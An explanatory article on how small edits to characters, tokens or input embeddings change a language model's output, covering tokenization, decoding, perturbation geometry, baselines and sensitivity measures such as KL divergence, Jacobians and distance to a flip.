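# How small changes to one token or character alter a language model's output, and where the output stops making sense

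## From a typed character to the model's output

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, adds one piece, and repeats the process with the longer text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Much of their input contains small errors, because users mistype and software that reads scanned pages confuses "rn" with "m" (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026, *When Is Noise Response Universal?*). Such an error may leave the model's answer unchanged, lead to a different answer, or, in bad cases, produce text that doesn't answer anything.

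Researchers study this sensitivity by making one small change to the input and comparing the new output with the old one. They may change a character or a token, which is the piece of text (a word, part of a word or a single character) that the model treats as one unit. The model represents each token as a list of numbers. Researchers with access to those numbers can also change them directly by any amount, including amounts far smaller than the difference between the numbers for two words.

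### From text to the next token

This section follows the short prompt "Are apples red?" through a language model. A program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that list. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024, *From Tokens to Words*). A typical tokenizer splits this prompt into four tokens: "Are", " apples", " red" and "?", with each space belonging to the word after it. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a rarer word is split. "Data visualization empowers" becomes "Data", " visualization", " em" and "powers".

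Token numbers are arbitrary labels, so the model uses each one to look up a row in a table of values learned in training. The row is the token's input embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers). According to Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean — Sort Of*, the list has 4,096 entries in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in OpenAI's older GPT-3. The four tokens of the example therefore enter Llama 3 as 16,384 numbers, not counting any special tokens the software adds. Training tends to give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so the vector for "dog" is closer to the one for "cat" than to the one for "chair".

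From here on each position in the prompt has its own running vector, the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time, and both add their results to the stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step for layer $\ell$ as

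$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after that layer and $h_0$ is the input embedding. (GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, also adds a vector for the token's position before the first layer.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as the sum of the original embedding and the output of every earlier layer. This matters for anyone who disturbs an embedding. The disturbance stays in the sum unless some later layer cancels it, and every layer on the way up computes its own contribution from the disturbed sum. Attention also runs in one direction only, from earlier positions to later ones. A change at " apples" cannot affect the vectors at "Are", but it can reach " red" and "?".

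After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the final position, rescales it and multiplies it by a matrix that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, the logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Suppose only three tokens could follow "Are apples red?", and their logits are 3 for "Yes", 2 for "No" and 0 for "It". Softmax gives them probabilities of about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%.

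The model must still output one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "Yes". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so about one run in four would begin with "No". Cho and colleagues describe the usual settings for adjusting the draw. Temperature divides the logits before softmax, so a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "Yes" to 88%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 55%. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities together exceed p. With p at 0.4, that set contains only "Yes".

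The model adds the chosen token to the end of the prompt and repeats the calculation until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Because of this loop, a tiny shift can have no visible effect or a very large one. If a perturbation moves the logits of "Yes" and "No" from 3 and 2 to 2.8 and 2.3, greedy decoding still picks "Yes" and a reader notices nothing, although the probability of "Yes" has dropped to 60%. If it moves them to 2.5 and 2.6, the answer opens with "No", and the model generates the rest of the answer as a continuation of that word.

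### Three ways to change the prompt

Replacing a character or a token is a text edit, so the tokenizer and the look-up table run on the new text. An embedding perturbation instead adds a vector to an input embedding after the look-up, leaving the text unchanged.

A one-letter typo can replace a word's single token with several others. In "Are applws red?", the word "applws" is not in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer builds it from shorter pieces, perhaps "app", "l" and "ws". Several unrelated embeddings replace the embedding of " apples", and " red" and "?" move to later positions. Kaplan and colleagues give real examples for "development", which their tokenizer stores as a single token. Without its "p", the word becomes "de", "vel" and "oment". With a stray "f", it becomes "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment". Their typos, all made in words of more than four letters, split the words into two to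 five pieces.

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives an example of a typo that produces a misleading token. The word "young" is one token, but the typo "youneg" splits into "you" and "neg". In any character experiment, a typo changes the spelling and usually the number of tokens, so either change could cause a difference in the model's behaviour. To control for this, the researchers split the correct spelling into the same number of tokens as the typo, for example "y" and "oung".

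Tao and colleagues measured the effect by token-edit distance, which is how much two token sequences differ. At equal rates of corruption, meaning equal shares of characters or of words, replacing characters produced 4 to 10 times as much token-edit distance as deleting whole words, because deleting a word removes only its own tokens. A text has several times more characters than words, so the ratio for single edits should be lower. They also found that, at the same token-edit distance, removing a content word shifted the model's internal representation more than respelling one did, so the distance alone does not show how much the meaning changes.

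The model's layers can also partly recover a word that has been split into pieces. Kaplan and colleagues fed split words to Llama 2 and checked, layer by layer, whether the vector at the last piece was closest to the embedding of the whole word. It was for more than 80% of the correctly spelt words they had split by hand, at the best layer, and for about 40% of words with typos. The early layers bring information from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the feed-forward parts then add a representation of the complete word to the residual stream. If the model recovers the word, its answer is more likely to stay the same, but it may still change.

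Replacing one token with another is simpler. In "Are bananas red?" the number of positions stays the same and only one row of the input changes. However, the experimenter can't freely choose the size of the change, because it equals the distance between two rows of the table, and no token lies a hundredth of the way from " apples" to " bananas".

An embedding perturbation can go there. If $e$ is the embedding of " apples", the experimenter feeds in

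$$e' = e + \delta$$

and chooses the vector $\delta$ freely, down to the precision with which the computer stores numbers. Setting $\delta = 0.01\,(e_{\text{bananas}} - e_{\text{apples}})$ gives one hundredth of the token swap. The vocabulary supplies only a finite set of embeddings in a continuous space, so $e'$ almost always corresponds to no text at all, and no typed prompt could have produced it. The layers do their arithmetic on it all the same. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) accordingly treats the model as a function of many variables, with the embeddings as its input and the log probability of the next token as its output. A function of that sort has slopes, and one can ask how steep they are.

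In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 the question "Are … red?", filling the gap with mixtures of the embeddings for "apples" and "bananas". As the mixture shifted from apples to bananas, the answer changed smoothly from "yes" to "no", although the mixtures matched no known token. When they asked for the most common colour of the mixed fruit, the prediction at the middle of the range was "green", and some other models gave the same result. Apples and bananas are both fruits, which makes this a favourable case. Moving an embedding the same distance in an arbitrary direction might have a different effect.

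### Who can make each change

Anyone who can type into a chat window can edit text, but perturbing an embedding requires a way to bypass the tokenizer. People who run an open model on their own machine can do this because the embeddings are ordinary arrays in memory. On a server, it depends on the operator. The *Prompt Embedding Inputs* page in the manual for vLLM, a program that serves language models, describes a setting that lets requests carry vectors in place of text. It advises operators to enable the setting only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the engine. The sender also needs vectors that suit the model. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* lists access to the model's embedding layer, or to a compatible embedding model, as a prerequisite.

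Vectors can also come from another component. *Prompt embeddings on Neuron*, from Amazon Web Services, mentions multimodal encoders, which turn material such as images into vectors that the language model can process alongside text. If a chatbot accepts pictures, a user can change some of the numbers that reach the layers by altering a few pixels, without access to the model's internals. This control is indirect, because the user can supply only vectors that the encoder produces from an image.

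Someone who can only send text to a model can roughly approximate a small perturbation. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) does this by replacing a token with its nearest neighbour in embedding space. This is the smallest embedding change the vocabulary allows at that position, but it may still be large.

### Three outcomes

The output after any change falls into one of three categories. In these invented examples, the model's answer to the original prompt was "Yes, many apples are red, though some are green or yellow."

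| Outcome | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | The same text, token for token | Yes, many apples are red, though some are green or yellow. |
| Changed but coherent | A different text that still reads as an answer to something | No, ripe bananas are usually yellow. |
| Degenerate | A text that no longer works as any answer, such as endless repetition, scrambled tokens or a near-empty reply | Yes red red the red red the red red red red |

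The middle category covers a wide range of outputs, including a harmless synonym, a false statement about apples, and the banana sentence, which is good English but useless to the person who asked. How often edits make answers wrong is a measure of accuracy, which can fall a long way without the model producing any degenerate text. Comparing the new output with the old one shows only whether they differ, so recognising degenerate text requires separate detectors.

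It is also harder to judge whether an output is "unchanged" when the model samples, because two runs on the same prompt can differ. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* therefore compares the distributions of responses before and after a swap instead of comparing single responses. A single pair of texts is much easier to interpret under greedy decoding, but the probabilities can shift even when the texts are identical, as in the example where "Yes" fell from 70.5% to 60% and remained the most likely answer.

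An experiment by Marro and colleagues shows why the middle category needs a name. They gave Llama 3 a sentence containing the word "apple" four times, asked how many fruits the sentence mentioned, and scaled down the weight of those tokens in the attention calculation, as if each were only a fraction of a token. The model's answers moved through 1, 2, 3 and 4 as the weight varied, even though it had not been trained on such input. All of these answers were coherent, but most were wrong for the text as written.

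Random noise can have equally mild effects. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) added small random vectors to the embeddings of a chain of reasoning and let the model continue from two points, one of which had a high sensitivity score. The reasoning stayed coherent from both. This was a demonstration at chosen positions with deliberately small noise, and larger vectors could have quite different effects.

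## Choosing what to perturb and by how much

An experimenter who perturbs a prompt with a vector must choose the prompt position and layer at which to add the vector, as well as its direction and length. Each choice can affect whether the same model looks robust or fragile.

### Position and layer

The model calculates the next token from the stream at the last position, so a vector added there affects the answer directly, whereas a vector added at " apples" can affect it only if later positions take in information from it. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, perturbed only the last of ten tokens. The total perturbation also grows with the number of positions perturbed. If each of 128 positions receives a vector of length $r$, the input as a whole moves by $\sqrt{128}\,r$, or about $11r$.

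A token has the same input embedding in every prompt, so an experimenter can get all the necessary distances from one table. After the first layer, the vector at " apples" also contains information from earlier tokens, so it differs from prompt to prompt. Researchers call such an intermediate vector an activation. Heimersheim and Mendel perturbed activations in the residual stream between the first and second layers of GPT-2.

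How the output changes as a perturbation grows depends on the layer perturbed. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, moved activations in GPT-2 Large step by step from one prompt's values to another's. The more layers there were between the change and the point of measurement, the less the early steps affected the output and the more abruptly it changed later. A measurement at layer 6 is therefore a poor guide to what the same relative change would do at the embeddings.

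### Direction

The simplest perturbation changes one coordinate, for example by adding 0.1 to the 17th entry of the embedding. It is easy to repeat, but testing every coordinate of a Llama 3 embedding takes 4,096 runs. Most meaningful differences between words also involve many coordinates.

A random perturbation changes every entry in the vector. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it is also nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of entries, so with 4,096 entries it is about 1/64. A random perturbation of length 1 therefore moves " apples" only about 0.016 towards or away from " bananas". A perturbation of the same length aimed at " bananas" moves it the full distance of 1, so the two experiments test very different things.

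The experimenter can also follow a gradient, the direction in which a chosen output score rises fastest at first. That direction depends on the model, the prompt and the score, and it takes an extra calculation to find.

### Yardsticks for size

The length of a perturbation means little without something to compare it to. Noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1 per coordinate has a length of about 6.4 over 4,096 coordinates, because length grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. Embedding scales also differ between models. The embedding table provides three comparisons: the length (or norm) of the embedding itself, its distance to the nearest other token, and the typical distance between two tokens, which measures the spread of the whole table.

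Suppose the embedding of " apples" has length 10, its nearest neighbour is " apple" at a distance of 2, and two tokens picked at random are usually 8 apart. The experimenter adds a vector of length 1 to the embedding of " apples".

| Yardstick | Value in this invented example | Relative size of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the embedding | 10 | 10% |
| Distance to the nearest other token | 2 | 50% |
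| Typical distance between two tokens | 8 | 12.5% |

The change is minor as a percentage of the embedding's norm, but it covers half the distance to another word. The two measures can differ this much because embeddings may share a large common component, which adds to every vector's norm but doesn't help distinguish one token from another. A percentage of the norm can therefore understate the change.

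The distance to the nearest token also has a weakness, because it matters mainly for perturbations that head towards a token. If the vector of length 1 points in a random direction, it is almost perpendicular to the line from " apples" to " apple", and the distance to " apple" grows from 2 to about $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2} \approx 2.24$. Even a random vector of length 6 would leave the perturbed vector closer to " apples", at 6, than to " apple", at about 6.3, although it would then be far from both, in a region with no token nearby.

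The scale changes again inside the model. In GPT-2's embedding table, several other tokens lie within a distance of 4 from the token "$". Heimersheim and Mendel put the typical distance between two activations after the first layer at about 50, so 4 is 8% of it. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) reports a mean distance of 81.59 before layer 6, where 4 is about 5%. If a paper reports "a perturbation of length 4" without giving the layer, readers can't tell whether the change is negligible or as large as the distance between two tokens.

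### Changes of length and changes of direction

Most language models contain normalisation layers, which rescale a vector before the attention and feed-forward parts read it. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + b$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $g$ and $b$ are learned in training. Doubling $x$ doubles both $x - \mu$ and $\sigma$, so the result stays the same, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Llama models use a simpler version that doesn't subtract the mean but still cancels any common factor.

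Normalisation reduces the effect of a change in the stream vector's length but doesn't remove it. Each layer reads a normalised copy of the stream but adds its result to the original. If the vector entering a layer doubles in length and keeps its direction, the attention part adds the same vector as before, which now has half its former weight relative to the stream. Later parts of the model therefore receive a vector that points in a slightly different direction. In GPT-2, scaling only the token embedding changes the direction even before the first layer, because the embedding is added to an unscaled position vector.

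It helps to split a perturbation into a part along the original vector, which changes the vector's length, and a perpendicular part, which mainly changes its direction. A perpendicular perturbation of length 1 turns a vector of length 10 by 5.7 degrees and a vector of length 2 by 26.6 degrees.

*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares changing the direction of vectors with changing their length in Pythia, a family of open research models, at sizes from 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. At small displacements, changing direction did up to 42.9 times as much damage to the language-modelling loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. But changing length reduced accuracy by up to 21.1% more on a test of subject-verb agreement. The pattern didn't carry over to other architectures. An experimenter who ignores length, assuming that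 normalisation cancels any change to it, could therefore miss an effect, and which effect depends on the model.

To study direction alone, researchers can move a vector along the surface of a sphere. *Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses such a rotation, which one can write as

$$x(\theta) = \cos\theta\; x + \sin\theta\; \lVert x \rVert\, u$$

where $u$ is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to $x$ and $\theta$ is the angle of the turn. The length of $x(\theta)$ is the same at every angle, and the angle takes the place of distance as the measure of size.

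The sphere is also useful for a path between two inputs. If two vectors of length 10 are at a right angle, the midpoint of the straight line between them has a length of only 7.1. Equal steps along that line turn the vector unequally, by 14 degrees over the first fifth of the path and 22.6 degrees over the middle fifth. A model that responded evenly to direction would therefore seem to respond faster in the middle, which matters in any search for a sudden change. Shinkle and Heimersheim therefore interpolated the direction on a sphere and changed the length evenly from one endpoint's to the other's, so that no vector on the path became unusually short.

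It takes little extra work to run the experiment both with the length held constant and with it free to vary. *Finding features in Transformers* (2026) reports that some directions in Google's Gemma 2-9B had much stronger effects than others at constant length. The difference remained when the researchers added the vectors and let the length vary.

### The geometry around a token

A fixed distance can also mean different things for different tokens in the same model, because some tokens have many close neighbours and others have few. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, NeurIPS 2025) tests how regular these neighbourhoods are.

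A manifold is a shape that looks like ordinary flat space from close up, with the same number of dimensions everywhere. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional manifold. Many theories of language models assume that token embeddings lie on or near a smooth manifold. Robinson and colleagues' null hypothesis, the assumption that a statistical test tries to refute, was that the embeddings around a given token lie on a smooth manifold without strong curvature.

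At each token, they counted how many other tokens lay within a radius $r$ and watched the count grow with $r$. On a $d$-dimensional manifold the count grows roughly as $r^d$, so

$$\log N(r) \approx d \log r + \text{constant}$$

and a plot of the two logarithms is a straight line with slope $d$. Doubling the radius multiplies the count by 4 on a surface and by 8 in a solid. A statistically significant change of slope means that the number of dimensions changes with distance, and the manifold hypothesis fails at that token.

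They also tested a looser hypothesis, the fibre bundle, under which the slope may fall as the radius grows. For example, a long, narrow strip looks two-dimensional up close and more like a line from farther away. If the slope rises, the token violates this hypothesis too.

Three GPT-2 tokens illustrate the method. The line for "#" had a steady slope of about 53. The slope for "¢" changed at a radius of roughly 3.9, and for "$" it changed at 3.8 and again, upwards, at 4.0. None of the three reached the strict significance level of 0.001 that Robinson and colleagues used for their counts. In the April 2025 preprint those counts were:

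| Model | Tokens tested | Reject the manifold hypothesis | Reject the fibre-bundle hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 |

The test rejects the manifold hypothesis for only about one token in a thousand. The true number of irregular tokens could be higher, because passing the test doesn't show that a neighbourhood is regular. It could also be lower, because at a significance level of 0.001, chance alone would produce about 50 rejections in 50,000 separate tests and 32 in 32,000, which is close to the counts in the table. Robinson and colleagues say their p-values account for multiple testing, and if that correction covers every token listed, this objection no longer applies. Even without the correction, the smallest p-value in each model stays below 0.01 when multiplied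 by the number of tokens, so the evidence that some tokens are irregular is stronger than the evidence for how many there are.

Strong curvature in a smooth surface can also cause a rejection. The straight-line rule holds only up to a certain radius, which is smaller where the surface curves strongly. Robinson and colleagues estimated that radius by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens, and if they set it too high, the test may have rejected smooth surfaces for this reason.

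The irregular tokens are often fragments of words or tokens that can only begin a word, such as "affect" in GPT-2. Llemma and Mistral share a vocabulary, but mostly different tokens are irregular in each, so training must shape the neighbourhoods around tokens. An experimenter can't reuse distances from one model in the other, even for the same token.

From this geometry, Robinson and colleagues infer that a prompt containing an irregular token will probably get a less stable response than a prompt with the same meaning and no such token. They argue for this with a theorem. Let $w$ be the number of tokens in the model's context window, $\ell$ the number of entries in an embedding, and $d$ the dimension of a smooth space that contains all the tokens. If one collects $m$ output tokens, with

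$$\frac{2wd}{\ell} < m \le w,$$

then for "generic" transformers (nearly all of them, in a mathematical sense) the irregularities of the input space persist in the output. With the dimension estimated at small radii, Mistral meets the condition from 97 output tokens on. GPT-2 would need 1,038 tokens and has a window of only 1,024, although it passes with the lower dimension found at larger radii.

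They did not measure the instability, since they never ran prompts through the models or compared responses. They leave the effect of irregular tokens on output to future experiments. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the effect, so an irregularity could persist in the output and still change the probabilities too little to alter a single word. The direct test would be to perturb irregular and ordinary tokens by the same fraction of the distance to their neighbours, then compare the outputs.

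### Random baselines

To call a direction sensitive, we need ordinary directions to compare it with. Isotropic noise, which favours no direction, is a poor baseline because activations vary widely along some directions and hardly at all along others. Suppose that nearly all the variation in GPT-2's 768-entry activations lay along 20 directions. An isotropic vector would put on average only 20/768 of its squared length, or 2.6%, along those directions and the rest along directions the model rarely uses. Almost any vector taken from real text would seem sensitive by comparison.

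A fairer baseline copies the covariance of real activations, the table of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. The researcher computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ over many texts, finds a matrix $L$ with $LL^\top = \Sigma$, and draws

$$x_{\text{random}} = \mu + Lz$$

where the entries of $z$ are independent normal random numbers. These vectors match the average position and spread of real activations without coming from any text.

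Heimersheim and Mendel already used this correction, having found that GPT-2 was much less sensitive to isotropic noise. They started from an activation $x_{\text{base}}$ and moved either towards an activation from an unrelated text or towards a covariance-matched random vector:

$$d_{\text{real}} = x_{\text{real}} - x_{\text{base}}, \qquad d_{\text{random}} = x_{\text{random}} - x_{\text{base}}$$

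With both directions scaled to the same length, moving towards a real activation changed the next-token probabilities at a shorter distance. This result is consistent with a theory that the model suppresses diffuse noise and responds to the directions in which it stores concepts.

Lee and Heimersheim found a flaw in the comparison. Both directions contain $-x_{\text{base}}$, so each step partly erases the original activation, which itself has a large effect. They added two types of direction without this term, which they called mixtures. One was the difference between two real activations from other texts, and the other was the difference between two covariance-matched random vectors. They tested each type of direction on about 2 million tokens of web text, perturbing GPT-2 small's activations before layer 6 by lengths from 0 to 101. They measured the effect as the average KL divergence,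 which grows as the new next-token probabilities move away from the original ones.

Directions that subtracted the original activation changed the output more than mixtures did, for both real and random vectors. Real and random mixtures had almost the same effect, so the apparent advantage of real activations nearly disappeared, but random mixtures still had a clearly larger effect than isotropic noise. Repeating the comparison on 15 million tokens gave the same result. Lee and Heimersheim say the subtraction likely influenced the earlier results, but they don't isolate the mechanism, and it isn't obvious why subtraction would favour real activations when both of the older directions included it. They also warn that the pattern was less clear in individual curves than in the averages.

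Heimersheim added a note to the original post saying that, as of September 2024, he was "less confident" in the result on sensitive directions and that the baseline might largely explain the difference. The note doesn't change the post's other main result, on plateaus around real activations. Later that month, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) again reported that the model was more sensitive to perturbations towards activations it had generated than to perturbations in random directions. Perturbing towards another activation normally involves subtracting the original one, so the same doubt may apply to this result.

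Using covariance-matched mixtures as the baseline also changed the interpretation of an earlier result about sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rebuild an activation from a small number of learned directions. The rebuilt activations had seemed to disturb GPT-2 far more than random errors of the same size. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed this for isotropic noise, but found that at layer 6 the rebuilt activations disturbed the model about as much as the mixtures did. At other layers the match was less consistent.

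Some directions stand out even against this stricter kind of baseline. *Finding features in Transformers* computed a language direction from the average difference in activations between thirty matched prompts in English and Mandarin, and took its random directions from differences between activations on unrelated web texts. In Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B, the language direction produced a strong response at much smaller angles than the random ones. *Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs* uses an even more closely matched baseline. It averages differences between randomly paired activations, so the baseline direction is built the same way as the feature direction but lacks the shared concept.

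All of these comparisons were in the residual stream, where the covariance-matched perturbation and the real mixture had nearly the same effect. For an input embedding, the experimenter can compute the mean and covariance from the embedding table and use the difference between two unrelated tokens as the real mixture. The two perturbations may not have such similar effects there, because embeddings have not passed through any layer and their spread differs from that of activations.

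## Measuring the response to a small perturbation

An experimenter can measure how much a perturbation changes the last residual-stream vector, the logits, the probabilities, or the token that greedy decoding picks. The choice affects the result, because a perturbation may move the vector a long way and leave every probability unchanged, or barely change the probabilities and still change the first token of the answer.

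### Four measures of change

The distance between final vectors is $\lVert h' - h \rVert$, where $h$ is the stream vector at the last position after the last layer and $h'$ is the same vector in the perturbed run. This distance counts some changes that have no effect on the text. The final normalisation cancels a change in the vector's length alone, and some shifts raise every logit by the same amount, which does not change the probabilities because softmax depends only on differences between logits.

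The KL divergence compares the next-token probabilities themselves:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p$ is the original distribution and $q$ the perturbed one. The result is zero only if the two are identical. It measures the size of a change but doesn't show whether the model shifted probability towards another answer or gave more to the one it already favoured.

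The logit margin is the difference between the two highest logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. An experiment should track the same two tokens throughout, for example the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", so that the margin turns negative when "No" becomes more likely. Recomputing the margin as "highest minus second-highest" each time gives a positive number even after the two tokens swap places. A margin between two fixed tokens can still miss a third token that becomes more likely than both.

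Finally, the experimenter can record whether the top token changes. A reader sees this change under greedy decoding, but a yes-or-no result doesn't measure how close the top token came to changing.

The table applies these measures to the earlier example, in which "Yes", "No" and "It" had logits of 3, 2 and 0. The example has no stream vectors, so the distance is between the two lists of logits.

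| New logits (Yes, No, It) | Distance | KL divergence | Margin, Yes minus No | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 (unperturbed) | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 8, 7, 5 | 8.7 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 2.8, 2.3, 0 | 0.36 | 0.025 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2.5, 2.6, 0 | 0.78 | 0.13 | −0.1 | No |
| 6, 2, 0 | 3 | 0.56 | 4 | Yes |

Adding 5 to every logit produces the largest distance but leaves the output probabilities unchanged. Raising the logit for "Yes" to 6 produces the largest KL divergence, although the model has only become more certain of its original answer. The top answer can also change with almost no divergence. If two logits of 2.51 and 2.49 swap values, the KL divergence is about 0.0002.

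All of these numbers describe one position in the text. A perturbation that doesn't change the first token of an answer may change the thirtieth, and a change from "Yes" to "Sure" may not matter. To cover a longer answer, the experimenter can append the original answer to both the original and the perturbed prompt and measure the response at each answer token. Both runs then have the same text before each token, apart from the perturbation.

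Researchers who test many perturbations can report either the average response or the largest. *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) defines sensitivity as the average divergence over a chosen distribution of perturbations, and notes that the worst case is an upper bound on this average. If nine perturbations give a divergence of 0.01 and a tenth gives 0.91, the average is 0.1, which is ten times the divergence of the first nine and about a ninth of the largest.

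### The Jacobian and directional sensitivity

For very small perturbations, slopes predict the response. Let $x$ be the embedding of " apples", with the rest of the prompt fixed, and let $z(x)$ be the list of logits. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is a table of slopes. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which logit $i$ changes as coordinate $j$ of the embedding increases. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

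$$z(x + \delta) \approx z(x) + J(x)\,\delta$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an embedding of 4,096 entries, the table holds about 410 million slopes, but an experimenter rarely needs them all. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the directional sensitivity is $\lVert J(x)v \rVert$, the distance the logits move per unit of perturbation along $v$. Two runs are enough to estimate $J(x)v$:

$$J(x)v \approx \frac{z(x + tv) - z(x)}{t}$$

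The step $t$ should be small, though not so small that rounding error swamps the difference.

The largest directional sensitivity over all directions is the Jacobian's largest singular value, $\sigma_{\max}$. Suppose a model had only two input coordinates and two logits, with

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

A unit step along the first coordinate moves the logits by 3, one along the second moves them by 0.5, and one in the direction halfway between them moves the logits by 2.15. The most that any unit step can move the logits is $\sigma_{\max} = 3$.

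The typical response to a random direction depends instead on the Frobenius norm $\lVert J \rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $J$. For $n$ input coordinates, the root-mean-square response is $\lVert J \rVert_F / \sqrt{n}$. In the two-coordinate example this is $3.04/\sqrt{2} = 2.15$, not far below the worst case. In 4,096 dimensions, if only one direction had any effect, the typical response would be 1/64 of the worst case.

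A perturbation along the direction with the largest singular value changes the logits the most, but it might raise them all together. Measuring how close the model is to another answer requires the slope of the margin, which is how fast the gap between the top logit and a competing one changes with the perturbation.

### The distance to a flip

Let $a$ be the top token, $b$ a rival, and $m(x) = z_a(x) - z_b(x)$ the margin between them. The gradient $\nabla m$ is the vector of the margin's slopes, which the experimenter can get by subtracting row $b$ of the Jacobian from row $a$. To first order,

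$$m(x + \delta) \approx m(x) + \nabla m \cdot \delta$$

The two tokens tie when the right-hand side is zero, so a flip requires $\nabla m \cdot \delta = -m$. The product $\nabla m \cdot \delta$ equals $\lVert \nabla m \rVert\,\lVert \delta \rVert \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. It is most negative when $\delta$ points exactly against the gradient. The shortest perturbation that produces a tie therefore has length

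$$\lVert \delta \rVert_{\min} \approx \frac{m(x)}{\lVert \nabla m(x) \rVert}$$

If the margin is 0.62 and the gradient has a norm of 2, moving one unit against the gradient lowers the margin by 2, so the distance to a flip is 0.62/2 = 0.31.

A lower-ranked token can overtake the top token at a smaller perturbation than the runner-up would. For example, a third token with a margin of 1.5 and a gradient norm of 6 would overtake it at a perturbation of size 0.25. A careful calculation therefore divides the margin by the gradient norm for every plausible alternative and takes the smallest result.

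In 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between a random direction and the gradient is 1/64. About half of random vectors lower the margin, and a typical one of these lowers it only 1/64 as fast as the worst direction does. The required length therefore rises from 0.31 to 0.31 × 64, or about 20.

This second figure is not a usable prediction. A random vector of length 20 would be twice as long as the embedding of " apples" in the earlier invented example, and adding it would turn that embedding by about 63 degrees, to a place where the slopes may be completely different. Errors from curvature also grow faster than the linear estimate. Increasing the length from 0.31 to 20 in one direction multiplies the linear term by 64 and the leading curvature term by about 4,100. The real flip could come at a length of 5, another token could become the top prediction first, or there might be no flip at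 all.

The calculation explains why a model can tolerate random noise and still be fragile. A random vector of length 1 changes the margin by about 2/64, or 0.03, which is 5% of the 0.62 margin. An aimed vector of length 0.31 removes the whole margin and causes a flip. An experimenter could try thousands of random vectors of length 1, see no flip, and wrongly conclude that the model is stable at that distance.

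### The Token Constraint Bound

*Beyond Confidence* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Token Constraint Bound, a measure of stability under perturbations of the final hidden state $h$, the vector that the model multiplies by its output matrix to get the logits. The measure does not account for how the layers change an input perturbation before it reaches $h$, so a prompt could score well even if the layers greatly amplify small changes to its embeddings.

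The bound is

$$\delta_{\text{TCB}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert J \rVert_F}, \qquad \lVert J \rVert_F^2 = \sum_i p_i^2\, \lVert w_i - \mu \rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the probabilities with respect to $h$, $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, $w_i$ is that token's row in the output matrix, and $\mu$ is the average of the rows weighted by probability. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable change in the list of probabilities. To first order, no perturbation of $h$ shorter than $\delta_{\text{TCB}}$ changes the list by more than $\epsilon$.

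This bound doesn't measure how large a perturbation must be to change the top token, although Liu and colleagues describe it as the largest perturbation the model can withstand before its dominant prediction changes significantly. Suppose all rows of the output matrix are 1 unit apart. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the bound is $7.9\,\epsilon$. If a hundred tokens tie at 1% each, the bound is $14.2\,\epsilon$, even though the slightest perturbation can change which of them leads. Spreading the probability makes every $p_i^2$ small, so a model can appear very stable when no token has a clear lead.

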